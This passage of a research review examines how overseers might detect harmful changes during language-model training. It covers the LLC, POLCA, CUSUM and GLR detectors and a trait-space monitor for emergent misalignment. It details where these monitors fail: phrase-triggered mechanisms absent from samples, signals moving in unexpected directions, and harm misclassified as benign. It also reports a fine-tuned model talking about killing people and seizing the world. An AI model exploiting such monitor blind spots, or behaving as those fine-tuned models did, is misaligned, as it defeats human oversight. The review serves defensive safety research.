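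When many changes overlap, one more barely affects the slope of the loss curve. Suppose 10,000 equal changes each take 1,000 steps and begin at random points in a run of 100,000 steps. About 100 are in progress at any time, and this number varies randomly by about 10. One extra change steepens the curve by 1%, well within the random variation of about 10%.

Changes can also cancel each other out. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, studied how Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters learn to match a verb to its subject, using ten training runs for each size. At first the models almost always prefer "is" to "are", because "is" is more common in the training text, so they do well on singular subjects and badly on plural ones. Around steps 128 to 512, accuracy rises sharply for simple plural subjects. It falls just as sharply for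 sentences such as "The athlete near the bikes is", in which a plural noun comes right before a singular verb.

The models seem to have switched from choosing the more common verb to choosing the verb that agrees with the nearest noun. Average accuracy across all sentence types does not show this switch. It improves little until steps 256 to 512, then rises gradually in the smaller models. Michaelov and Arnett could separate the sentence types because psycholinguists had designed the sentences to differ in known ways. They expect this to be harder outside grammar, where researchers seldom have a theory to guide them.

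Two mechanisms that form together can also look like one. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions. The model needs a separate attention pattern for each group. When the groups differed clearly in importance, the loss fell in three distinct stages. When they differed only a little, the stages overlapped and the bumps in the loss were less pronounced. When all three were equally important, the model learned one pattern first and the other two at the same time, so the loss showed only two stages. An overseer who traced the second stage to one familiar pattern might not look for another.

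### A change on inputs missing from the sample

A signal can register a change only if it is measured on inputs that reveal the change. Grokking is a well-known example. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts how Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. The networks reached almost zero loss on their training examples while still guessing on all the others. After much more training, they suddenly solved the others too. The training loss could barely fall any further, so only a test on unseen examples could reveal the change.

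The LLC also depends on the sample. Using their refined LLCs, Wang and colleagues found that two induction heads had nearly equal values on ordinary text but different values on code.

The definition of the LLC suggests that it could miss some mechanisms entirely. This is an argument from the mathematics, and the experiments described here did not measure it. Divide the parameters into two groups, $u$ and $v$, and suppose that $u$ affects the model's output only on inputs missing from the sample. The loss on the sample then depends on $v$ alone, and the volume of low-loss parameters is a product:

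$$V(\epsilon) = \text{vol}(u) \times V_v(\epsilon)$$

The first factor is the volume of all nearby settings of $u$, which stays the same as $\epsilon$ shrinks. It therefore changes the constant $c$ in the volume formula but not the exponent, which is the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues note this for a single unused parameter, and the same argument extends to a group of them.

For example, a model might learn a mechanism for harmful behaviour that acts only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. If the sample doesn't contain the phrase, the parameters that matter only to this mechanism don't raise the LLC.

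Real networks rarely keep mechanisms this separate. The mechanism would probably share parameters with others, and some parameters would have to keep it inactive on ordinary text. Changing these parameters could raise the loss on the sample, so they would contribute to the LLC.

It's also unclear how such a mechanism would form if the phrase never occurred in training, because the training loss would not directly reward it. It could still arise as a by-product of learning something else, but that learning might itself move the signal.

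The argument is therefore most convincing when the relevant inputs occur in the training data but not in the sample, which can easily happen when those inputs are rare. If one token in a million is relevant and such tokens occur independently, a sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing none.

### A gradual change

Whether a change looks abrupt depends partly on how often developers save the model. A change that takes 1,000 steps can fit between two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, where it looks like a single jump. Dahiya and Blondin also studied a separately trained Pythia-160M with checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. The same change would span 20 of those intervals. If it lowered the mean loss by 0.02 nats, the loss would fall by 0.001 nats per interval on average, no more than the fluctuation assumed earlier.

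Comparing checkpoints further apart adds these small steps together, but also includes everything else the model learned in between. Pythia-160M's loss fell by 1.05 nats between steps 1,000 and 10,000. A slow change that lowered the loss by 0.02 nats would account for about 2% of that fall, and it would be impossible to identify from the total alone.

Some gradual changes may consist of many abrupt ones. Michaelov and Arnett conclude that their models learned agreement through a series of breakthroughs that were not visible in the average. In such cases, a finer signal can show separate steps where the average shows a slow curve. The token-level results of Wang, Yang and colleagues also favour this view, although a wide S-shaped curve can fit a slow decline, so a good fit alone doesn't show that a token's loss dropped abruptly.

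Other changes may be gradual however finely researchers measure them. In the name task, the suppressing head's attention to the repeated name and its effect on the output both grew while accuracy recovered. A misaligned aim could also strengthen gradually, in which case dividing the signal into smaller parts would give only curves that change slowly.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

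*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), a method for finding abrupt changes that don't show in a smooth loss curve. POLCA splits each change in loss by example and by direction in parameter space.

Splitting the loss by example is not always enough, because one token can depend on several skills. To predict a digit in a sum, a model must add the right pair of digits and know whether to carry a 1 from the column before. If it learns these skills at different times, the loss on that token mixes them. Kangaslahti and colleagues assume that learning a skill moves the parameters in a particular direction, so that each skill affects a different part of the loss.

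Let $\Delta_b$ be the distance that the parameters move along direction $b$ between two checkpoints. The part of the change in loss on example $x$ that comes from this movement is approximately

$$\text{POLCA}(x,b) \approx g_b(x)\,\Delta_b + \tfrac{1}{2}h_b(x)\,\Delta_b^2.$$

The loss on $x$ has slope $g_b(x)$ and curvature $h_b(x)$ along the direction $b$. If the slope is −2 and the parameters move by 0.01 along $b$, the first term is −0.02 nats. Adding up these values from the start of training gives a curve for each example in each direction, called its projected loss.

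The full procedure has four steps:

1. At regular intervals, find the direction in which the mean loss curves most steeply, leaving out directions already chosen.
2. Calculate the projected losses, and drop any direction along which their mean rises over the run. Such directions probably reflect oscillation and not learning.
3. In each remaining direction, drop the tokens whose projected loss rises.
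4. Group the remaining curves by shape with a clustering algorithm, and discard the outliers.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. The mean loss levelled off at around step 1,000 of 10,000. They dated each curve's breakthrough to the point where its change over the next 100 steps most exceeded its change over the previous 100. They counted a cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if its average breakthrough date came after step 1,000.

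They also checked whether any cluster corresponded to carrying. A cluster's purity is the share of its tokens that require a carry. The comparison included an earlier method, Loss Change Allocation (LCA), which splits the loss by individual parameter:

| Curves used for clustering | Highest carry purity | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss on each token | 51.4% | 0% |
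| LCA | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with the standard directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Clustering the exact losses largely separated the digits by position, because the model learned the positions at clearly different times, but did not isolate carrying. POLCA isolated carrying, with 73.6% of the carry tokens in its purest cluster, not counting outliers.

The purity figure comes from the best cluster across as many as 50 directions, and the researchers needed the correct labels to identify that cluster. The definition of a breakthrough sets no minimum size. Every curve has a point where its slope changes most, however slightly, so the 35.5% includes any cluster in which this point comes late enough. The low figure for random directions suggests that the late breakthroughs are not simply noise. It also shows that the choice of directions matters much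 more for finding late changes than for isolating carries.

The second model had 40 million parameters and learned to predict text from English Wikipedia. The researchers dropped four of its 30 directions because the projected loss rose along them. In 22 of the remaining 26, at least one cluster had a simple label, meaning that one or two parts of speech described most of its tokens or the words just before them. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for one kind of noun phrase and rose for a similar kind, much as the gains and losses cancelled in the agreement experiment. When the researchers clustered the exact losses instead, they saw breakthroughs only very early in training.

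Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings that performed best on arithmetic, where they knew the skills, and used similar ones for English. The English experiment is therefore a modest test of whether a method tuned on known changes can find others. The result is encouraging, but a simple label shows only that the tokens in a cluster have similar grammar, not that a new mechanism formed.

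### How far POLCA solves the problem

POLCA works best on changes that overlap in time, because it can separate them if they affect different examples or directions. If such changes are common, most of the breakthroughs it finds will presumably be harmless.

The clustering method is less suited to rare inputs. The English experiment sampled 12,600 tokens and required at least 300 in each cluster. To collect 300 examples of something that affects one token in a million, researchers would need a sample of about 300 million tokens. They could lower the minimum, but would then find more clusters that arise by chance.

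POLCA also cannot reveal a mechanism that affects none of the examples it is given. Every example's loss has zero slope and curvature along that mechanism's direction, so POLCA has no change in loss to split. If the loss changes gradually along every direction, the projected losses will also change gradually.

The filters could also remove the evidence an overseer most wants to find. In the English model, the researchers dropped an average of 6,655.5 of the 12,600 tokens per direction because their projected loss had risen. This makes sense for studying what a model has learned. But a harmful change might make the model worse at predicting some of the measured text, and this step would discard those tokens.

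POLCA is also retrospective. It takes its directions from checkpoints across the whole run and filters them by their total effect up to the end. An overseer partway through training would have only the earlier directions and could not yet tell which would lower the loss in the long run.

The checkpoints and computation that POLCA requires are a further obstacle. For the arithmetic model, Kangaslahti and colleagues calculated POLCA at least once every 20 steps, or at least 500 times in the run. The public Pythia models have only 154 checkpoints for 143,000 steps, so their curves would contain less information for clustering. Finding the directions of steepest curvature also takes a lot of computation for a large model, even though the method avoids calculating the full Hessian.

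The researchers suggest that directions requiring less compute might work almost as well at larger scales. Their results support this for isolating a skill such as carrying, where random directions still reached a purity of 90.2%. But few late breakthroughs showed up along random directions, and those are the changes an overseer would need POLCA to find.

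## Changes that move the signal but not the alarm

A change can clearly affect the signal and still raise no alarm, because the detector's score responds only to certain kinds of movement. Statisticians study this problem as quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes the aim as detecting a change as soon as possible while limiting false alarms. The best-known rule in this field is simple enough to show exactly which changes a detector will miss when it is tuned to a different one.

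### The CUSUM rule

The Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, in 1954. Its designer supplies two probability distributions. One, $f_0$, describes the signal before the change, and the other, $f_1$, describes the signal expected afterwards. The score starts at zero, and each new reading $x_t$ updates it:

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right)$$

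The logarithm is positive when a reading is more probable under $f_1$ than under $f_0$, so $W$ accumulates evidence for the expected change. $W$ never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't build up a deficit that a later change would have to overcome. The alarm sounds when $W$ reaches a threshold $h$.

For example, suppose the readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer expects the mean to rise from 0 to 1. The logarithm then equals $x_t - 0.5$. Readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 take the score to 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4.

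Such a rule can be judged by its average time to a false alarm, which is the mean number of readings before an alarm when nothing has changed, and its detection delay, which is the number of readings between a change and the alarm. Raising $h$ increases both. For CUSUM, the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$, and the delay is roughly $h$ divided by the average increase in the score per reading after the change, which is 0.5 here. A threshold of 6.9 therefore gives an average of at least 1,000 readings between false alarms and a delay of about 14 readings. With one reading per checkpoint and the usual Pythia spacing, that delay would be 14,000 training steps, about a tenth of the run.

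If both distributions are correct, no rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Lau and Tay (2019) recount this result, by Moustakides, in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*. The standard theory also requires independent readings and an $f_0$ that stays the same until the change. Training signals violate this, because the loss and the LLC drift as the model learns. A designer would have to subtract the expected trend first, and any error in that trend would become an error in $f_0$. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) tested the effect of such errors on sequences of yes-or-no outcomes. With both the old and the new rate set too high by 0.1, CUSUM did substantially worse than a method that doesn't require the rates in advance.

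### The average step after an unexpected change

Now let the signal change to a distribution $g$ that the designer did not expect. Multiplying and dividing by $g$ inside the logarithm gives the average step of the score:

$$\mathbb{E}_g\left[\log\frac{f_1}{f_0}\right] = \mathbb{E}_g\left[\log\frac{g}{f_0}\right] - \mathbb{E}_g\left[\log\frac{g}{f_1}\right] = \text{KL}(g\|f_0) - \text{KL}(g\|f_1)$$

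The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\text{KL}(g\|f)$ measures how badly $f$ describes readings that come from $g$. It is the average, over those readings, of the logarithm of the ratio of a reading's probability under $g$ to its probability under $f$. It equals zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The score therefore tends to rise if $f_1$ describes the new readings better than $f_0$ does, and to fall if $f_0$ describes them better. Even a large change raises no alarm if it leaves the signal closer to $f_0$ than to $f_1$.

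For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between their means. If the mean shifts to −3 when the designer expected 1, the average step is $4.5 - 8 = -3.5$. Other shifts give these results for the same detector, with $h = 6.9$:

| New mean | KL from $f_0$ | KL from $f_1$ | Average step | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 | After about 3 readings |
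| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | After about 14 readings |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 | −0.25 | Only by chance |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | Only by chance |
| −3 | 4.5 | 8 | −3.5 | Only by chance |

The shift to −3 is three times as large as the expected one, but it makes an alarm less likely than no change would, because only readings above 0.5 raise the score. About 31% of readings exceed 0.5 before the shift, and about one in 4,300 do afterwards. The detector also misses the shift to 0.25, which is in the expected direction but too small.

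Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, worked out these effects for CUSUM in general. When the average step is positive, the delay is at most about $h$ divided by that step. When it is negative, they give the delay as infinite. This slightly overstates the delay, because enough high readings in a row would still take the score from zero to the threshold, but for a large shift in the wrong direction that would take far longer than any training run.

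A small mismatch between the change a rule is tuned to and the change that occurs adds little delay. In the simulations, each reading was a pair of numbers whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.5. By the delay formula, a rule tuned to a correlation of 0.3 takes about 27% longer to raise an alarm than one tuned to the true value. But if a designer tuned the rule to 0.5 and the correlation moved to −0.5, the rule's average step would be about −0.52, so it would raise an alarm only by chance, even though the correlation would be as strong as expected.

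Wu and Yang also found that a wrong $f_1$ does not affect the false-alarm guarantee, because it depends only on readings from before the change. A team could therefore confirm the promised false-alarm rate on any number of quiet periods without learning whether $f_1$ resembles the change they are worried about.

### Signals that move in the wrong direction

A designer who calibrated an LLC detector on the formation of induction heads would choose an $f_1$ in which the LLC rises, but the LLC fell in three of the ten stages that Hoogland and colleagues identified. If each checkpoint's change in the LLC, relative to the expected trend, shifted down by three times its usual fluctuation, the calculation for a mean of −3 would apply and the score would stay close to zero.

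The direction of a signal can also mislead people who think they know what a bad change looks like. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, on artificial images. Each image had three known properties, so Kakati could measure how accurately a linear readout recovered them from the encoder's output. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this accuracy fell abruptly during training and never returned to its peak.

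Meanwhile the training loss kept falling, and a measure called effective rank rose. Engineers treat a fall in effective rank as a sign of "collapse", in which an encoder's outputs come to vary in only a few directions, so the risk of collapse appeared to be falling too. After the decline began, eight of the 11 signals that Kakati tracked without using the known properties made the declining runs look better than the others at every checkpoint.

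Kakati then applied CUSUM and two similar rules to every signal, with thresholds set on runs that used a different distribution of shapes. The best combinations of signal and rule raised an alarm within ten epochs of the start of the decline in 9 of 26 cases. An epoch is one pass through a fixed quantity of training data. He picked these combinations after seeing the results, and they also raised alarms in some runs without a decline.

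LiDAR, another measure of effective rank, did much better by accident. It compares groups of related images, and Kakati mistakenly built the groups from images with the same energy but different shapes. This version flagged most of the declines on time with few false alarms. It would not work in an ordinary training run, because building the groups requires knowing which properties matter and varying them separately. LiDAR also rose during the decline, so using it to choose the best checkpoint would have meant choosing a damaged one.

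The experiment used one image generator, small encoders and a simplified training method. Its three rules are also not enough to show that the signals contained no usable warning. But the damage was real and the signals moved, so the experiment is a good example of how a detector can miss a change even with enough data.

### Two-sided rules

The simplest way to catch a fall in the mean that the first CUSUM misses is to run a second one tuned to a mean of −1. Its score changes by $-x_t - 0.5$ at each reading, so after a shift to −3 it rises by an average of 2.5 per reading and raises an alarm in about three readings.

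The second rule adds a source of false alarms. To keep at least 1,000 readings between false alarms overall, each rule needs a threshold of $\log 2{,}000$, or 7.6, instead of 6.9. This adds only between one and two readings to the delay for a shift of the expected size.

Tracking more signals slows detection. An overseer who tracks 100 signals, such as a separate LLC for each attention head, needs 200 rules and a threshold of about 12.2. The delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift in one signal then grows from 14 readings to about 24. The rules also miss small changes spread across many signals. If all 100 signals rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, all 200 scores still tend to fall.

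A two-sided rule for the mean also misses changes that don't affect the mean. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) states that a procedure designed to detect changes in one feature of a distribution isn't guaranteed to detect changes that leave that feature intact. For instance, if the readings keep a mean of 0 but their standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.1, almost none will be above 0.5 or below −0.5, so both scores will stay at zero.

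Researchers can look for a wider range of changes once a run is over. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* applied CUSUM to its grammar scores, along with a broader method that also responds to changes in variance. The broader method repeatedly splits the whole curve wherever that most improves the fit, so it needs no $f_1$. But the researchers trimmed both ends of each curve to avoid edge effects, and an overseer watching a run in progress needs to detect changes at the end of the curve.

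### Rules that search over many possible changes

A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) rule replaces the single expected change with a family of distributions $f_\theta$. At each reading, it searches for the starting point $k$ and the member of the family that best explain the readings since then:

$$G_t = \max_{k \le t}\; \max_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=k}^{t} \log\frac{f_\theta(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

If the family contains every normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best choice of $\theta$ is the average of the readings since $k$. After a shift to −3, the score grows by about 4.5 per reading, as fast as it would in a CUSUM tuned to −3 in advance. A shift to 0.25 also raises the score eventually, by about 0.03 per reading. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (2025) uses a test of this kind when the new distribution is largely unknown.

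The search needs a higher threshold because some member of a large family will fit random noise quite well. For one fixed stretch of readings and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the threshold for a single signal is about 5.4, and a shift of one standard deviation reaches it after about 10 readings on average. With 100 independent signals and a family that allows any combination of shifts, the threshold rises to about 75, and the same shift in one signal takes about 50 readings. The wide search has an advantage over the 200 separate rules, since it would also find the thinly spread change in about 50 readings.

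GLR rules also require a lot of memory and computation, as *Keeping the Best* notes, so engineers usually restrict the search to a window of recent readings. This limits how much evidence can build up. In 20 readings, a shift of half a standard deviation adds only 2.5 to the score on average, less than half the single-signal threshold of 5.4. A slow change could therefore pass through the window without raising an alarm.

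Other approaches avoid the full search. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes mixture rules, which average over the possible changes, and adaptive rules, which estimate the new distribution from recent readings and use that estimate in CUSUM. The designer of an adaptive rule must choose how much past data to use for the estimate.

*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) developed a minimax robust rule, which instead uses the least favourable member of the family. If the mean could rise to any value from 1 upwards, the designer tunes CUSUM to 1, and every larger rise also gives a positive average step. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) extended this idea to a monitor that can take only one of several measurements at a time.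 Its rule minimises the worst-case delay while limiting how often the monitor uses each measurement before the change. This could suit an overseer who lacks the compute to estimate the LLC at every checkpoint.

These methods all still need a known family of possible changes or a way to estimate new ones. A GLR rule whose family contains only shifts in the mean gains no evidence of a change from the shrinking standard deviation described above. *Separating an Outlier from a Change* (2019) notes that when the change can be arbitrary, it is hard for any procedure to perform optimally against every alternative.

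### Ignoring a harmless change

Wider searches also catch more benign transitions. Chen, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change*, studied how to flag a bad change while ignoring a harmless one, which they call confusing. They assume that readings are independent and that at most one change, either bad or confusing, occurs at an unknown time. They also assume that the designer knows the distribution of readings before any change ($f_0$), after a bad change ($f_B$) and after a confusing change ($f_C$). The average time to a false alarm must be at least $\gamma$ both when nothing changes and when a confusing change occurs.

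Ordinary CUSUM is sometimes enough. In one of their simulations, the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 in a bad change and falls to −0.5 in a confusing one. A CUSUM tuned to the rise ignores the fall because its average step is negative after the fall. This is useful here because the fall is harmless, but the same property would also hide a harmful fall.

In the hardest case, the mean is 0 before any change, 0.5 after a bad change and 1 after a confusing but harmless one. A *change score* that compares $f_B$ with $f_0$ rises by 0.125 per reading after the bad change, but by 0.375 after the confusing one. A *harm score* that compares $f_B$ with $f_C$ tells the two changes apart, but it also rises by 0.375 per reading before any change. Running both scores from the start and waiting until both have passed their thresholds doesn't work either, because the harm score may be so high when a confusing change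 arrives that it is still above its threshold when the change score passes its own.

Chen and colleagues proposed two procedures to solve this:

- Successive CUSUM (S-CuSum) runs only the change score until it reaches its threshold. It then starts the harm score from zero and raises an alarm when that reaches its own threshold.
- Joint CUSUM (J-CuSum) runs both scores together but resets the harm score to zero whenever the change score returns to zero. It raises an alarm when both have reached their thresholds.

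With both thresholds at $\log\gamma$, they prove that S-CuSum meets the false-alarm requirement. For large $\gamma$, its worst-case average delay is at most about

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{\text{KL}(f_B\|f_0)} + \frac{\log\gamma}{\text{KL}(f_B\|f_C)}.$$

No procedure that meets the requirement can have a delay much below $\log\gamma$ divided by the smaller of these two divergences, so S-CuSum takes at most about twice as long as the best possible procedure. In the hardest case, with $\gamma = 1{,}000$, these formulas give a delay of about 110 readings for S-CuSum and a lower limit of about 55. Chen and colleagues give the same guarantees for J-CuSum, although their proof relies partly on approximations. J-CuSum was faster than S-CuSum in all their simulations.

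The guarantees depend on correct descriptions of both changes. Suppose in the hardest case the harmful change takes the mean to 2 instead of the expected 0.5. The change score rises quickly, by 0.875 per reading, but the harm score falls by 0.625 per reading, because a mean of 2 is closer to the harmless distribution than to the expected harmful one. The procedure therefore classifies the change as harmless, even though the shift is four times the size of the expected harmful one.

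Lau and Tay had studied a similar problem earlier. In their example, a motor's vibrations change harmlessly when it goes from idle to active, and also change when a bearing fails. Either change can come first, which is closer to a training run, where a model goes through benign transitions before and after any harmful one. Their rule is a simplified GLR that searches a window of recent readings for when the harmless change might have happened. It needs four distributions, one for each combination of changes. They also developed a version in which the distribution after the change belongs to a known family with unknown parameters, so the designer must choose the right family but doesn't have to describe the harmful change exactly.

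### Defining harm by its consequences

No one appears to have directly extended the procedures of Chen and colleagues to a harmful change of unknown form. Recent work on deployed models instead defines a harmful change by its consequences. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) raises an alarm when a model's risk, its average error by some chosen measure, rises too far above its normal level. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) raises one only when a change in the data makes the current decision inadequate. Neither method requires a description of the change itself.

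*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) measured the effect of adding such a condition. It studied models that make predictions from tables of data, and raised an alarm only when a general test detected a shift in the data and a second test detected a drop in the model's confidence. Adding the confidence test increased the share of benign shifts that correctly raised no alarm from 50% to 83%, while the share of harmful shifts detected fell only from 80% to 77%. The confidence test can only remove alarms, so it can't recover a harmful shift that the general test missed. On one dataset, the confidence test alone caught every harmful shift, but the general test and the combination each caught 37%.

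These methods monitor changes in the data that reach a finished model, not changes in the model during training. To use them on training, an overseer would need a measurement that gets worse when misaligned behaviour begins. Error on ordinary tasks might not rise, and there is no obvious reason why a model's confidence in its predictions would fall when it acquires a new aim.

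## Tests on fine-tuning runs the detector had not seen

Researchers can look for such a measurement by studying emergent misalignment, because they can produce this harmful change on demand and test the model's behaviour at every checkpoint. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) calibrated a monitor on some fine-tuning datasets and tested it on others to see whether a detector that works on known harmful runs also works on new ones.

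### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the model talked about killing people and taking over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. The training data contained no such statements, and models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way. Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow datasets.

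To measure the effect, researchers ask the fine-tuned model open-ended questions, such as what its one wish would be. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A coherent answer that scores below 30 for alignment counts as misaligned, and the share of such answers is the model's misalignment rate.

This rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on Betley and colleagues' eight best-known questions, which they had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

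The effect also varies between models and datasets. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. GPT-4o became more misaligned, but only two of the open models did so in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice affected all 12 open models, although many of the test questions were about harm and safety, which are closely related to that advice.

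### How suddenly it begins

In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, the alignment gap between the two copies stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 training steps and then widened sharply. By step 8 the model had learned 93% of the coding task. With medical advice, misalignment typically appeared earlier, at about 39% progress. A detector therefore can't rely on misalignment starting at a fixed point in the run.

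Turner and colleagues (2025) studied the onset with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Their smallest adapter consisted of a single pair of vectors. According to Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They looked for it in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the parameters, and in the direction of the adapter's path. If $v_t$ is one of the adapter's vectors at step $t$, the measure of direction is

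$$c_t = \cos(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t).$$

The value of $c_t$ is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line, 0 when it turns at a right angle and 1 when it reverses completely, so a sudden rise in $c_t$ indicates a turn. If a turn or a spike in the gradient norm reliably marked the onset, an overseer could detect the onset without testing the model's behaviour.

Rao and colleagues could not reproduce these signals reliably. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model did become misaligned, but the only spike in the gradient norm within a phase came at about step 200, and they consider it spurious. The adapter's path also turned sharply at about that step, but the turn did not match the misalignment scores. In later phases it turned repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

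The misalignment scores cited for this comparison appear to come from a run with a larger adapter, so the result is not a conclusive refutation. It still suggests that a signal marking the onset of misalignment in one set of runs can fail in another, even with the same kind of misalignment.

Rao and colleagues also found a flaw in their data. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model, and later training on risky advice no longer misaligned it. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, training on risky advice could misalign the model again. A detector calibrated on the original runs might have learned to recognise a change in answer length.

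Arnold and Lörch (2025) measured how much different aspects of a model's behaviour contribute to the overall change during fine-tuning. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, they found that alignment accounts for only about 3% of the change and deteriorates last, after shifts in style and persona have peaked. A general change detector applied to the model's outputs would therefore respond mostly to the new style.

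The onset may also be gradual. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually increased logarithmically as the training loss fell. But they compared misalignment with the loss rather than the training step, and in some runs the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, so this doesn't rule out a sudden onset.

### How the trait-space monitor works

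Nghiem and colleagues' monitor can detect a gradual onset because it compares each checkpoint with the model before fine-tuning. Small changes add up in this comparison, whereas comparing neighbouring checkpoints could miss them.

The monitor uses the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text. Nghiem and colleagues first looked for directions in these activations that correspond to seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait they wrote five instructions that call for it and five that call for its opposite. They combined every instruction with 30 questions and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model answered. This gave 150 lists of numbers for the trait and 150 against it. The direction for trait $k$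 is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

$$d_k = \frac{\bar h^+_k - \bar h^-_k}{\lVert \bar h^+_k - \bar h^-_k\rVert}$$

They took these activations from a single layer of each model. To choose the layer, they added the trait directions to the activations at several layers and looked for one where this changed the model's answers strongly without making them incoherent.

At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations to get $\bar h_t$. The drift along trait $k$ is

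$$x_k(t) = \frac{(\bar h_t - \bar h_0)\cdot d_k}{\lVert \bar h_0\rVert},$$

where $\bar h_0$ is the average before fine-tuning. For example, suppose a model had only two activations, its honesty direction was (0.6, 0.8), and fine-tuning changed the average by (1, −2). The numerator would be 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, a move away from honesty. Dividing by the length of $\bar h_0$ makes models with larger or smaller activations comparable.

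A regressor, a statistical model that predicts a number, then converts the seven drifts into a predicted misalignment rate. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%. Nghiem and colleagues compared three regressors. Ridge regression multiplies each drift by a fixed weight and adds the results. A random forest builds many decision trees and averages their predictions. Each tree sorts the calibration checkpoints into groups with similar drifts and predicts the average rate in a group. Gradient boosting also uses trees, but each one corrects the errors of those before it.

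To calibrate and test the regressors, they measured the real misalignment rate at every checkpoint using 72 of Betley and colleagues' questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if this rate was above 6%. They chose 6% using calibration data alone, because it gave about half as many misses as 5% with almost the same overall score.

These labels are somewhat noisy. If all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers is labelled safe and one with five is labelled dangerous. For a model with a true rate of 6%, the measured rate would typically vary by almost 3 percentage points by chance.

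### Results on three unseen datasets

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used LoRA and 1,000 examples for each run and took measurements at 13 checkpoints, ten steps apart. They repeated every run with three random seeds and calibrated a separate regressor for each model.

The four calibration datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, harmless mathematics problems, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some answers complying with harmful requests. The three test datasets were risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and sequences of numbers with sinister associations. The number sequences were meant to cause misalignment but did not in these models, so they served as a harmless test dataset.

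The test runs produced 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. With the random forest, the monitor missed 4 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms at 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). The table compares these results with other regressors and signals. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher predicted rate than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5.

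| Signal | Regressor | Misses | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven traits | Ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| "Evil" persona vector | Ridge regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Total size of the drift in activations | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
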